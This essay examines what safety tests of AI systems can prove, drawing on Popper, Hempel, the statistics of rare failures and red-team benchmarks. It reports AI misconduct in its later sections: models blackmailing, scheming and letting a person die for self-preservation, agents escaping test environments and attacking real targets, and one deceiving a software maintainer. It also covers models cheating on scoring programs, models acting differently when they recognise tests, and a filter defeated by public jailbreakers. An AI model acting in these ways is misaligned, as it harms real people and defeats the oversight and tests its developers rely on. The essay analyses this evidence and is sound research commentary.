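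Checking an agent can be slow even without trying the prompts one by one. *Pandora's Toolbox* proves that deciding whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent's memory and running time are limited and the checker has its full description. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in a reasonable time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise finds that the safety of a fixed, finite system is decidable but intractable in the worst case. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular agent may be much easier to check.

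*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) considers a tester in which an AI model proposes attacks on a program and a checker runs each one to see whether it works. Any attack the tester reports is real. But if the tester must give up after some number of attempts, there are infinitely many vulnerable programs in which it finds nothing, however good the model is. The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

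A better model finds more attacks within the same budget, but if it finds none, that still doesn't prove that none exist. Kang and Kim allow an exception where someone knows a limit on how far the search has to go. The limit for the hospital's agent is 10^5,000 prompts, which is far too many to test.

In practice, then, the claim is equivalent to a strictly universal one. The developer can change this by having patients choose from five menus with twenty options each. Patients could then send only 20^5, or 3.2 million, different requests, and a computer could try them all.

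### Every safeguard and some input

Some claims in this debate combine "every" with "some". A pessimist may hold that for every safeguard there is an input that defeats it. With s for a safeguard, i for an input and D for "defeats":

∀s ∃i D(i, s)

Breaking one safeguard doesn't prove that every safeguard can be broken. A safeguard that survives every attack for a year doesn't disprove that claim either, because an input that nobody has tried may still break it. Observation also can't settle the optimists' claim that for every attack, there is a safeguard that stops it. Both claims could be true, since attackers and defenders might keep overtaking each other indefinitely.

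In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), John Watkins called such statements "all-and-some" statements. He compared "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". If the first statement specifies that an umbilical cord once joined each person to their mother, an investigator knows how to look for her, and could refute the statement by discovering that somebody had started life in a test tube. The second doesn't specify how to find a soul-mate, so a lifetime of unsuccessful searching wouldn't count against it.

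The pessimist can likewise make her claim specific enough to test. She might predict that, for every filter a given company releases in 2027, independent testers will find a prompt that gets past it within thirty days. One filter that withstands serious testers for thirty days would refute her prediction.

In *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950, reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued against the rule that a sentence has empirical meaning only if observations could completely refute it. The rule excludes "there exists at least one unicorn" and any statement that mixes "all" with "some". It also allows a sentence to be meaningful while its denial is not. But if "every agent built this way is safe" makes sense, then surely so does its denial, "some agent built this way is unsafe".

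Hempel's other objection is that joining an untestable sentence to a falsifiable one with "and" makes a combined sentence that is falsifiable. His example was "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect." A safety claim can have the same problem. A developer could claim that the agent leaks in fewer than one message in 100,000 and has good intentions. A test could refute this claim, but passing the test would support only the part about leaks.

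Hempel's objections rule out falsifiability as a test of *meaning*, but Popper used it only to distinguish empirical science from other claims. The objections therefore count against a critic who calls AI pessimists' untestable warnings meaningless, but not against one who says only that the warnings aren't yet science.

Hempel and Watkins also argued about whether science uses mixed statements too. Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, replied that some of them are falsifiable when combined with other hypotheses. He also cited the physicists' hypothesis that every elementary particle has an antiparticle. Watkins (1958), in *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply*, answered that this hypothesis, together with a description of an experiment, had yielded a definite prediction that certain events should appear in the accelerator at Berkeley about once an hour. The example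 supports both of them, since physicists did use a mixed statement and tested it by adding a place and a rate.

Mongin (1986) notes in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* that Watkins's verdict applies only when there is no limit to the number of things in question. With a fixed list of safeguards and a maximum prompt length, someone could in principle check every pair of safeguard and prompt. But for a chatbot, that would mean checking each safeguard against the 10^5,000 prompts mentioned earlier.

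An all-and-some claim can still be useful. "Every substance has a solvent" conflicts with the testable hypothesis that gold is insoluble, so anyone who believes the first claim will keep looking for something that dissolves gold. Similarly, people who believe every safeguard has a weakness will keep attacking safeguards after others have given up. Watkins thought such pig-headedness was sometimes more fruitful for science than a sober acceptance of the evidence.

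### Both camps make every kind of claim

It would be convenient if pessimists always made existential claims and optimists always made universal ones. They don't.

| Form | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Any superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone | No message will make this agent leak |
| Existential | Some message will make this agent leak | A method of making superintelligence safe exists |
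| Mixed | Every safeguard has an input that defeats it | Every attack has a safeguard that stops it |

One benign superintelligence would refute Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, at least on any natural reading. But their exact wording, which Lawfare quotes, leaves two gaps that they would need to close before anyone could bet on it. The thesis covers any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", so a defender could say that a benign one had used different techniques. And it includes no deadline. With S for "is a superintelligence built with such techniques" and K for "kills everyone", the literal thesis is

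∀x (Sx → ∃t K(x, t))

where t is some time after x is built. That is an all-and-some statement. If we had lived happily beside a superintelligence for fifty years, a stubborn defender could still reply that it hadn't killed us *yet*. "Within ten years" would put a stop to this.

The thesis that any superintelligence built with such techniques will kill us doesn't strictly contradict the thesis that any such superintelligence will leave us alive, because both could be true. Stove (1978) observes in *Popper on Scientific Statements* that "there are no non-black ravens" and "there are no black ravens" would both be true if there were no ravens. Similarly, if governments heed the warning and nobody ever builds a superintelligence, both theses will be true simply because no superintelligence exists. We could therefore never learn from a ban's success whether the ban had been necessary.

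Yampolskiy makes another universal claim on the pessimists' side. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence for ever, any more than an engineer can build a perpetual motion machine. But an engineer could quickly refute the conservation of energy with a device that reliably put out more energy than it took in, whereas no short test could show that a method of control will last for ever. Yampolskiy also mentions software that would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and a method that lasted a century would at least refute a claim limited to that period.

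The optimist's existential claim is harder to prove than it looks. One look shows that a raven is white, but a method "works" only if every system built with it is safe in every situation that matters. The claim that some method works therefore includes a universal claim, which a few successful demonstrations don't prove. A successful attack is much easier to recognise, because anyone can run it and watch it work.

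Watkins discusses "there exists a solution to this problem" as a statement that no amount of failure could contradict. He imagines a man looking for the cure for a disease. If the man gives up after three years of hard research, he has in effect refuted the claim that this much work would find a cure. If he never loses hope, his belief has become an article of faith. An AI company that says it will solve safety in time could be in either position, depending on whether it has said when that time runs out.

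### When the decisive test comes too late

Some claims are testable but still of no use to anyone who has to decide what to do. Bertrand Russell raised the claim that atomic war may lead to the extermination of the planet as an extreme case against philosophers who tied meaning to verification. Hempel replied, in a footnote to his 1950 essay, that a statement needs only *conceivable* evidence to be meaningful, even if nobody can collect it.

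That reply shows that the claim "any superintelligence will kill everyone" is meaningful, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to allow one. The government needs a test result while it can still choose, and waiting for the decisive test means, in practice, letting a superintelligence be built.

With ordinary systems, testers can often get a result without waiting out the whole period a claim covers. To test whether the hospital's agent will leak within ten years, a developer could run ten years' worth of old emails through a copy of it in much less time. At 1,000 messages a day, that is about 3.65 million messages. The test is reliable only to the extent that future emails resemble the old ones.

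There are no past superintelligences to test a theory against, but we can test what the theory implies about existing systems, as Barnett and colleagues demanded. Armstrong and colleagues show how to do this even with very abstract arguments. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain kind of sentence about itself, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is hard to see how anyone could test this, since Lucas set no limit on what a machine can do. But the intuition behind his argument seems to be that such sentences cause real trouble for AI, and this yields a weaker prediction that researchers can investigate: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

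Armstrong and colleagues admit that the original author may reject the prediction extracted from a claim. They also warn against choosing an extreme version of an opponent's argument and a cautious version of one's own. Extracting a prediction often shows that a claim rules out less than it seemed to. For example, they discuss a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This result is compatible with a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it does not exclude very powerful AI, although it first appears to.

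A warning can have the same problem if it implies only that today's models will sometimes misbehave. A defender of a theory of doom has to derive a stronger prediction from it, such as that a particular kind of misbehaviour should become more common as models get better at planning. Researchers could check that before any superintelligence exists.

### How to write a claim that can lose

The critic can make "the agent could leak" testable by adding details. She names version 3 of the hospital's agent, since the company may change the product next month. She defines a leak as sending one patient's record to somebody else, and sets a deadline of 1 July 2027. Before anyone runs the test, she predicts that an independent tester will find at least ten leaks in 100,000 messages chosen by an agreed method. The developer can agree to the same terms and predict fewer than ten.

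Each addition makes the claim narrower and easier to refute. If the tester finds only three leaks, the critic has lost this bet, but she may still be right about version 4. The narrower claim is still more useful, because the unrestricted one gave nobody a reason to expect any particular result. Watkins explains this with mermaids. If a mermaid is in a region that we can search completely, we are certain to see her. If we can search only a random tenth of the region, the chance falls to one in ten. If she could be anywhere in an infinite universe, the claim that she exists gives us no reason to expect to see her.

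A *conditional commitment* adds a consequence, in the form "if a test shows X, we will do Y." The hospital might promise to switch off the agent after the tenth leak, and the critic might promise to drop her objection if there are fewer than ten. Such a promise stops both sides from agreeing on a result and then ignoring it, though it isn't itself a claim about the agent. Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 came from a commitment like this.

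Someone other than the person who made a prediction should judge it. Kurzweil, one of the best-known optimists, published many forecasts with dates attached in the 1990s. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess them, the forecasts were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate.

Yudkowsky has also given a probability for a forecast. He and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In early 2022 Christiano recorded on LessWrong the probability each of them gave to an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's was 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's was at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

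Yudkowsky won, and the result was at least twice as probable on his view as on Christiano's (0.16/0.08 = 2). If there had been no gold medal, the evidence would have favoured Christiano only slightly, by a ratio of about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). This was a real predictive success for a leading pessimist, but the prediction was about how fast AI gains abilities, which has little bearing on whether a very able AI would want to kill us.

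Anthropic built a filter to stop Claude from giving out dangerous information. In an estimated 3,000 hours of trying, 183 invited people found no one method that got past an early prototype on every forbidden question. In February 2025 the company put a later version online and challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, offering $20,000 for one method that worked on all eight. Within about a week, four people had got through all eight questions, one of them with a single method.

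"No single method defeats this filter on all eight questions" was a precise safety claim about a named system, and one person refuted it, though Anthropic hadn't promised that nobody would succeed. The prototype's clean record didn't carry over to the new version, which was a different system and, unlike the prototype, was open to anyone who wanted to try.

Nobody has yet found a bet that would settle the larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues had their worried and sceptical participants look together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. To move a sceptic from a 0.12 per cent probability of catastrophe to the worried group's 20 per cent, a result would have to be about 208 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. A single test that strong is hard to imagine before 2030. Eight independent results, each twice as probable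 if a catastrophe is coming, would be enough, since 2^8 is 256.

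## What a clean test record shows and what one failure shows

The hospital's developer and its critic can bet on how many messages in 100,000 will cause a leak, but Popper's simple logic doesn't cover such a bet. A single leak refutes the claim that the agent never leaks, but not the claim that it leaks in at most one message in 100,000. Strictly speaking, even fifty leaks wouldn't refute the second claim, since the tester might have been extraordinarily unlucky.

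### Why a claim about a rate needs a rejection rule

This problem worried Popper because physicists often make claims about probability, and he had proposed that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Suppose someone says a coin is fair, and it then lands heads on every toss. We would soon stop believing the claim, but no finite number of heads contradicts it. A fair coin has a tiny chance of landing heads a thousand times in a row, and anyone who tosses it long enough should expect to see that happen. No number of tosses can prove that the coin is fair either, so a claim about a rate is neither falsifiable nor verifiable.

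In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that if scientists were always free to blame chance, they could explain any regularity as an accident. Given enough time, particles that move at random will go through a period in which they happen to move just as the law of gravity requires, so someone could explain gravity by saying that we live in such a period. Popper therefore proposes a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. If experimenters can repeatedly produce a result that a claim makes improbable, they should treat the claim as "practically falsified". He presents this rule as a decision about method, because logic alone doesn't require it.

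Physicists hardly have to decide how improbable a result must be before they reject a claim, because a gas contains so many molecules that any sensible cut-off gives nearly the same answer. People who test AI systems have much smaller samples, so the cut-off matters a lot. The hospital's developer promised to withdraw the claim of "fewer than one in 100,000" if a tester found ten leaks in 100,000 messages. The table compares that promise with two stricter ones, on the assumption that leaks occur independently.

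| The developer withdraws the claim after | Chance of withdrawing it if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of keeping it if the true rate is 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 leak | 63% | 0.7% |
| 4 leaks | 2% | 27% |
| 10 leaks | about 1 in 9 million | 97% |

The promise favored the developer, because an agent that leaks five times as often as claimed would almost always pass. Withdrawing after one leak would be too harsh, because an agent right at the limit would usually fail. Four leaks is a reasonable compromise, though a hospital that cares more about missed leaks than about false alarms might choose three. The two sides need to agree on the number before the test, since six leaks would refute the claim under one rule but not under another.

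### The rule of three

Most developers hope to report no failures at all. If a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians often set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

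| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| Under 1 in a million | about 3 million |

At 1,000 messages a day, the hospital would need 300 days without a leak to support the developer's claim. If one leak occurs, the claim can still be supported, but it takes more messages. The same calculation with one failure gives about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the developer would need roughly 474,000 messages with only one leak.

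"95 per cent confidence" doesn't mean a 95 per cent probability that the claim is true. Suppose that 99 in every 100 agents of this type leak in 1 per cent of messages, and the other one never leaks. Of 10,000 such agents, about 490 leaky ones would pass 299 tests by luck, along with the 100 that never leak. An agent that passes still has an 83 per cent chance of being leaky. The tests were good evidence, since they cut the odds that the agent was leaky from 99 to 1 down to about 5 to 1, but the odds remain high because nearly all agents of this type leak.

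A clean record is also weaker evidence about future trials than it seems. Someone who considers every possible failure rate equally likely before testing, and then sees n clean trials, should put the probability that the next n are all clean at (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After 100,000 messages without a leak, that probability is just over a half, so the next 100,000 are almost as likely to contain a leak as not.

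Reliability engineers knew about this limit long before anyone tested chatbots. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone can't establish the extremely low failure rates people want from aircraft software. To support a rate below one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years. Running many machines at once would shorten the test, but engineers couldn't run nearly enough of them to make it practical.

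### When a clean record is stronger evidence than a failure

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that these numbers don't make clean safety tests nearly worthless. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts. Kaur asks how much each possible benchmark result should change someone's belief about which of two failure rates is correct, when one is twice the other. Kaur notes that the improvement safety reports most commonly claim is a halving of the rate of harmful replies.

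Take a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used one called AdvBench, and suppose the model gives harmful replies either 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratios, with the higher rate on top, are:

P(no failures | 0.1%) / P(no failures | 0.05%) = (0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

P(one failure | 0.1%) / P(one failure | 0.05%) = 2 × (0.999/0.9995)^519 ≈ 1.54

A clean record and a single failure are both weak evidence, though the failure is stronger. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate to 44 per cent after a clean record, or raise it to 61 per cent after one failure.

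If we instead compare failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean record over 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure also favours it, by about 7 to 1. A model would fail 5.2 times on average at the higher rate and 2.6 times at the lower one, so both results are more likely at the lower rate.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
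|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Favours the lower rate, 14 to 1 | Favours the lower rate, 7 to 1 |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | Favours the lower rate, 3.7 to 1 | Favours the lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Favours the lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | Almost no evidence | Favours the higher rate, nearly 2 to 1 |

The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, at what Kaur calls the *crossing rate*. It is easy to derive. With p for the higher rate, a clean record multiplies the odds of that rate by about e^(−np/2), and one failure multiplies them by about 2e^(−np/2). On a logarithmic scale the strength of the clean record is np/2 and that of the failure is ln 2 − np/2. They are equal when

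p = (ln 2)/n = 0.693/520 ≈ 0.13%

A clean record is the stronger evidence above the crossing rate, and one failure is the stronger evidence below it. At about 0.27 per cent, which is twice the crossing rate, one failure is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it is not evidence for either. The crossing rate is lower for a larger benchmark, and would be about seven in a million with 100,000 prompts.

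None of this justifies the claim that a model *never* fails. If a model can't produce a certain harmful output, testers can record one only by mistake, such as when the program that scores the replies misclassifies a harmless one. Suppose such a mistake happens 1 per cent of the time. A failure that testers have reproduced then favours "it can" over "it can't" by 100 to 1, while a clean record is almost no evidence for "it can't", because a model that can produce the output might do so very rarely. Kaur warns against comparing the 100-to-1 figure with the 0.77 above, because the two apply to different questions. The comparison would make one failure look about eighteen times as informative as a clean record.

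Popper's asymmetry therefore holds fully for whether a system can ever fail in a given way, but not for how often it does. A critic who shows the hospital one leak has proved that leaks can happen, but she may have shown almost nothing about their frequency. If the hospital had expected five leaks by now, finding only one suggests a lower rate than it expected, which helps the developer's case.

### How far the benchmarks reach

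Kaur examined eight published sets of test prompts, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven of the eight are large enough to reveal at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time if a model's true rate of harmful replies is 1 per cent, but none are if the rate is 0.1 per cent. At that lower rate, a model would get through AdvBench without a failure 59 per cent of the time. A clean result on AdvBench supports the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 174, and Kaur thinks developers should report that figure instead of saying only that they saw no harmful replies.

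How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds between a higher and a lower failure rate. A clean record then has to favour the lower rate by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts if the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, but 92,097 if they are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean record can't even double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. For harms that rare, Kaur says, researchers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

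Better attackers make each test more informative. If a team of experts can break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would give at the 0.1 per cent rate. If a second team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models but also 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure favours "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1, and five separate failures of this kind would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Testers therefore need to know how often an attack works on models that are safe enough, as well as how often it works on models known to be unsafe. The second figure is easier to obtain, but developers almost never report even that.

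These rates are invented, and the second would be hard to measure because nobody has a collection of models known to be acceptable. But the example shows why a week's work by a skilled attacker can be worth more than running thousands of prompts from a list.

### When tests don't count as trials

These calculations all assume that the trials are independent, that the test inputs resemble real ones, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Each assumption often fails, and the failures usually make a clean record look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

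Benchmarks often contain many variations of the same prompt. A model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too, so we learn less from ten of them than from ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as roughly 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2 per cent instead of 0.6. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation within families does raise the limit.

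What a test record shows also depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur discusses a test from 2023 in which Anthropic gave Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot, 328 prompts and flagged four of them, or 1.2 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. The rate that matters to users, the share of replies that were bad, is therefore missing. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made only one attempt.

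When agents can communicate, their test results may not be independent at all. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test's designers had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used a message board to exchange over 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. It would be equally wrong to count this as 1,200 independent failures or to count 1,200 communicating agents that behaved well as 1,200 independent clean trials.

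Unrealistic inputs are a more basic problem, because running more tests doesn't make up for them. If the hospital's agent leaks only when patients forward long email threads, and the testers never send one, they could run a billion tests without seeing a leak. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. By one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts were about three times as close to one another as to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary users, not attackers, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad tests of deliberate attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

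A mismatch can also make the model look more dangerous than it is. If testers choose the nastiest prompts they can find, the model will fail more often in the test than in a normal week at the hospital.

The third assumption fails if a model can recognise tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only a tenth of the tests count, so testers need ten times as many. If it recognises all of them, more tests don't help. Suppose the hospital gives a 50 per cent probability to "the agent never leaks", 48 per cent to "it leaks in 1 per cent of messages" and 2 per cent to "it leaks, but never in a test". A thousand clean tests all but rule out the second hypothesis. The probability of the third then rises from 2 to nearly 4 per cent, because it also predicts clean tests. This problem led Seth and Sankarapu to ask for evidence from inside the model.

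### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can avoid some of the limits of the rule of three by recording more than whether a model failed. A model's replies are partly random, so a prompt might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. Sending the prompt once would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong, but a researcher who can measure that chance directly would recognize the prompt as a near miss.

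Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They took a modest sample of prompts and estimated the probability that each would produce a certain bad behaviour. The highest probability in the sample grew in a regular way as they added prompts, and they used this trend to forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many. Engineers similarly use a few decades of river levels to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood would be.

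The method improves on ordinary pass-or-fail tests, which ignore near misses. But it extrapolates the trend from one pool of prompts. If real users send different kinds of prompts, or the model behaves differently once it is in use, the forecast can be badly wrong.

### What demonstrated failures have settled

In the online supplement to their book, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares list six lines of evidence for their view that AIs have strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Two are that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other scheming, and that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. A third is that, in a fictional scenario Anthropic wrote, models from several companies chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. The other three are antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, an update that made ChatGPT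 flatter its users excessively, and chatbots that drove some users into delusion or suicide.

These cases prove different kinds of claims about what AI systems could do. The fictional scenario shows that some input makes models choose to harm a person, but nobody was in danger. Ordinary users of a finished product received the flattery. All six cases refute the claim that developers can already train AI systems never to behave badly, though few developers would say they can.

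Barnett and colleagues don't dispute the cases, but they reply that the behaviour is rare and that it is human rather than alien, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. This resemblance is weak evidence that a system's drives are human. Developers train chatbots on an enormous amount of human writing, so even a system with very strange drives would probably express them in human ways. The resemblance isn't very comforting either, since a very powerful system that behaved like the worst people would be dangerous.

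They also argue that odd behaviour in response to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's training, reveals little about a future superintelligence, because the inputs from its surroundings won't be chosen to make it fail. That may be true, but many people will deliberately try to make it fail, and a system with hundreds of millions of users will also receive some very strange inputs by accident.

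The second half of the reply, that misbehaviour is rare, is a claim about how often it happens. Neither the six cases nor a general impression that chatbots are polite can show whether that claim is true.

In July 2026 a serious failure occurred while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Willison, a software developer who quotes the institute's technical paper, reports 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two tasks. As far as AISI knows, the attempts to cause harm failed. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer of a real software project.

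This showed that such a model *can* behave this way without anyone telling it to. The rate is harder to interpret. If no attempt contained more than one instance, it happened in 19 of 122 attempts, or about 16 per cent, but the attempts came from only two tasks, so they were far from independent. The conditions were also unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. A mistake in the tasks also left them with no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. A model in ordinary use might behave this way far less often, although people do give agents impossible tasks by accident.

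The incident alone didn't show what the model had intended. It might have thought everything was part of a fictional exercise, in which case it might never attack someone it knew to be real. AISI wrote in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that it wasn't sure how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

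In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did, so a newer model does not always behave better.

AISI has clean records too. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants, and found no confirmed case. The July incident doesn't contradict this, since it involved different behaviour in a different setting. But two of the models in the April study often refused to engage with some of the work. A model that refuses a task can't secretly sabotage it, so researchers shouldn't count its refusals as clean trials.

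OpenAI has also disclosed failures. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, described two in August. In one, an agent broke into a real website. AISI's 19 instances came from 122 attempts, so they give at least a rough rate. Without a total number of attempts, OpenAI's two cases prove that its agents sometimes act without permission but give almost no idea how often.

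Even a long list of failures doesn't show how often AI systems fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent severe. These are unverified public posts, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, so the 3.4 per cent is a share of complaints, not of tasks. The total could grow next year because agents behave worse, more people use them, or more people have heard of the website.

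### From whether AI agents cheat to how often

The debate about cheating is now largely about how often AI models cheat, rather than whether they do. *Reward hacking* means finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

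All 20 models cheated at least once, so knowing that a model could cheat doesn't help anyone choose between them. The cheating rates do help, because the highest is nearly eighty times the lowest. They are also a partial answer to Barnett and colleagues. In these tests, the best models rarely cheated, but Gemini 3.8 Flash usually did.

A small difference in cheating rates, such as 4 per cent against 3, doesn't show that one model is worse than the other. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but Faisal gives the range of uncertainty as 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Those repeats aren't independent, so the precision depends more on the number of different scenarios than on the number of runs.

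A measured rate also depends on the test as much as on the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared several audits of AI agents on hacking exercises. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the records it examined. Kouremetis found it in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts. The two figures have different denominators. Only 41.5 per cent of attempts in Kouremetis's study succeeded, so cheated successes made up about 15 per cent of all attempts, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. The audits also covered different models, and NIST says that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model.

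Instructions also changed the cheating rate. When Kouremetis gave 22 models a strict warning with a list of forbidden behaviour, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall. But eight models still succeeded by cheating under the strictest wording, and four models became more likely to cheat after a warning. A developer who reports a cheating rate therefore has to say what instructions the model was given.

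Automated monitors can miss cheating too, so AISI treats the cheating rates in its July study as lower limits. A clean record in such a study may only mean that the monitor missed the cheating.

### Evidence about a catastrophe

To judge the risk of disaster from a failure rate, we also need to know how many times people will run the system and how bad the failures will be. Three million clean trials support a rate below one in a million, but a service with that rate that handles a billion requests a day could still fail almost a thousand times a day. The company can apologise and carry on if each failure is a misdirected email, but three million clean trials are far too few if even one failure could kill a million people.

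Severity can also change while the rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm when they cheat, and hide the cheating better, even if they cheat no more often.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI system has killed a large part of humanity since then. If each year were an independent trial with the same risk, four clean years would put the yearly risk below about 53 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and that limit is too high to be reassuring. The years are also not alike, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. If the catastrophe in question is human extinction, anyone checking the record will find it clean, because nobody would survive to see a failure.

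People who think the risk is low therefore have to rely on something other than the test record, such as an account of why training produces good behaviour or why a system lacks the means to do serious harm. People who think the risk is high also need evidence or arguments beyond the record. When a model cheats on a programming task, that shows its training didn't remove cheating, but not that the model would seize power if it could.

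Medical researchers face a similar gap because they often measure something convenient, such as blood pressure, in place of what they care about, such as deaths. Kaur points out that this substitute, called a *surrogate endpoint*, supports conclusions about deaths only if it predicts deaths in the patients concerned. Cheating in tests could be a surrogate for more dangerous behaviour, an idea that appears in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Faisal describes some evidence for this idea from research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

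That is a link between small and larger misbehaviour in experiments. Cardiologists could check their surrogate against many thousands of deaths, but AI researchers have no catastrophes to check theirs against and can't collect any. To get from a cheating rate to a probability of disaster, they need a theory of how one leads to the other.

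## When an untested danger justifies a safeguard

Companies and governments have to choose safeguards for AI before anyone has a tested theory of how a cheating rate could lead to a disaster. They can't guard against everything that might go wrong, because the possibilities are endless. But if they wait for proof of each danger, they may not get it until a disaster happens.

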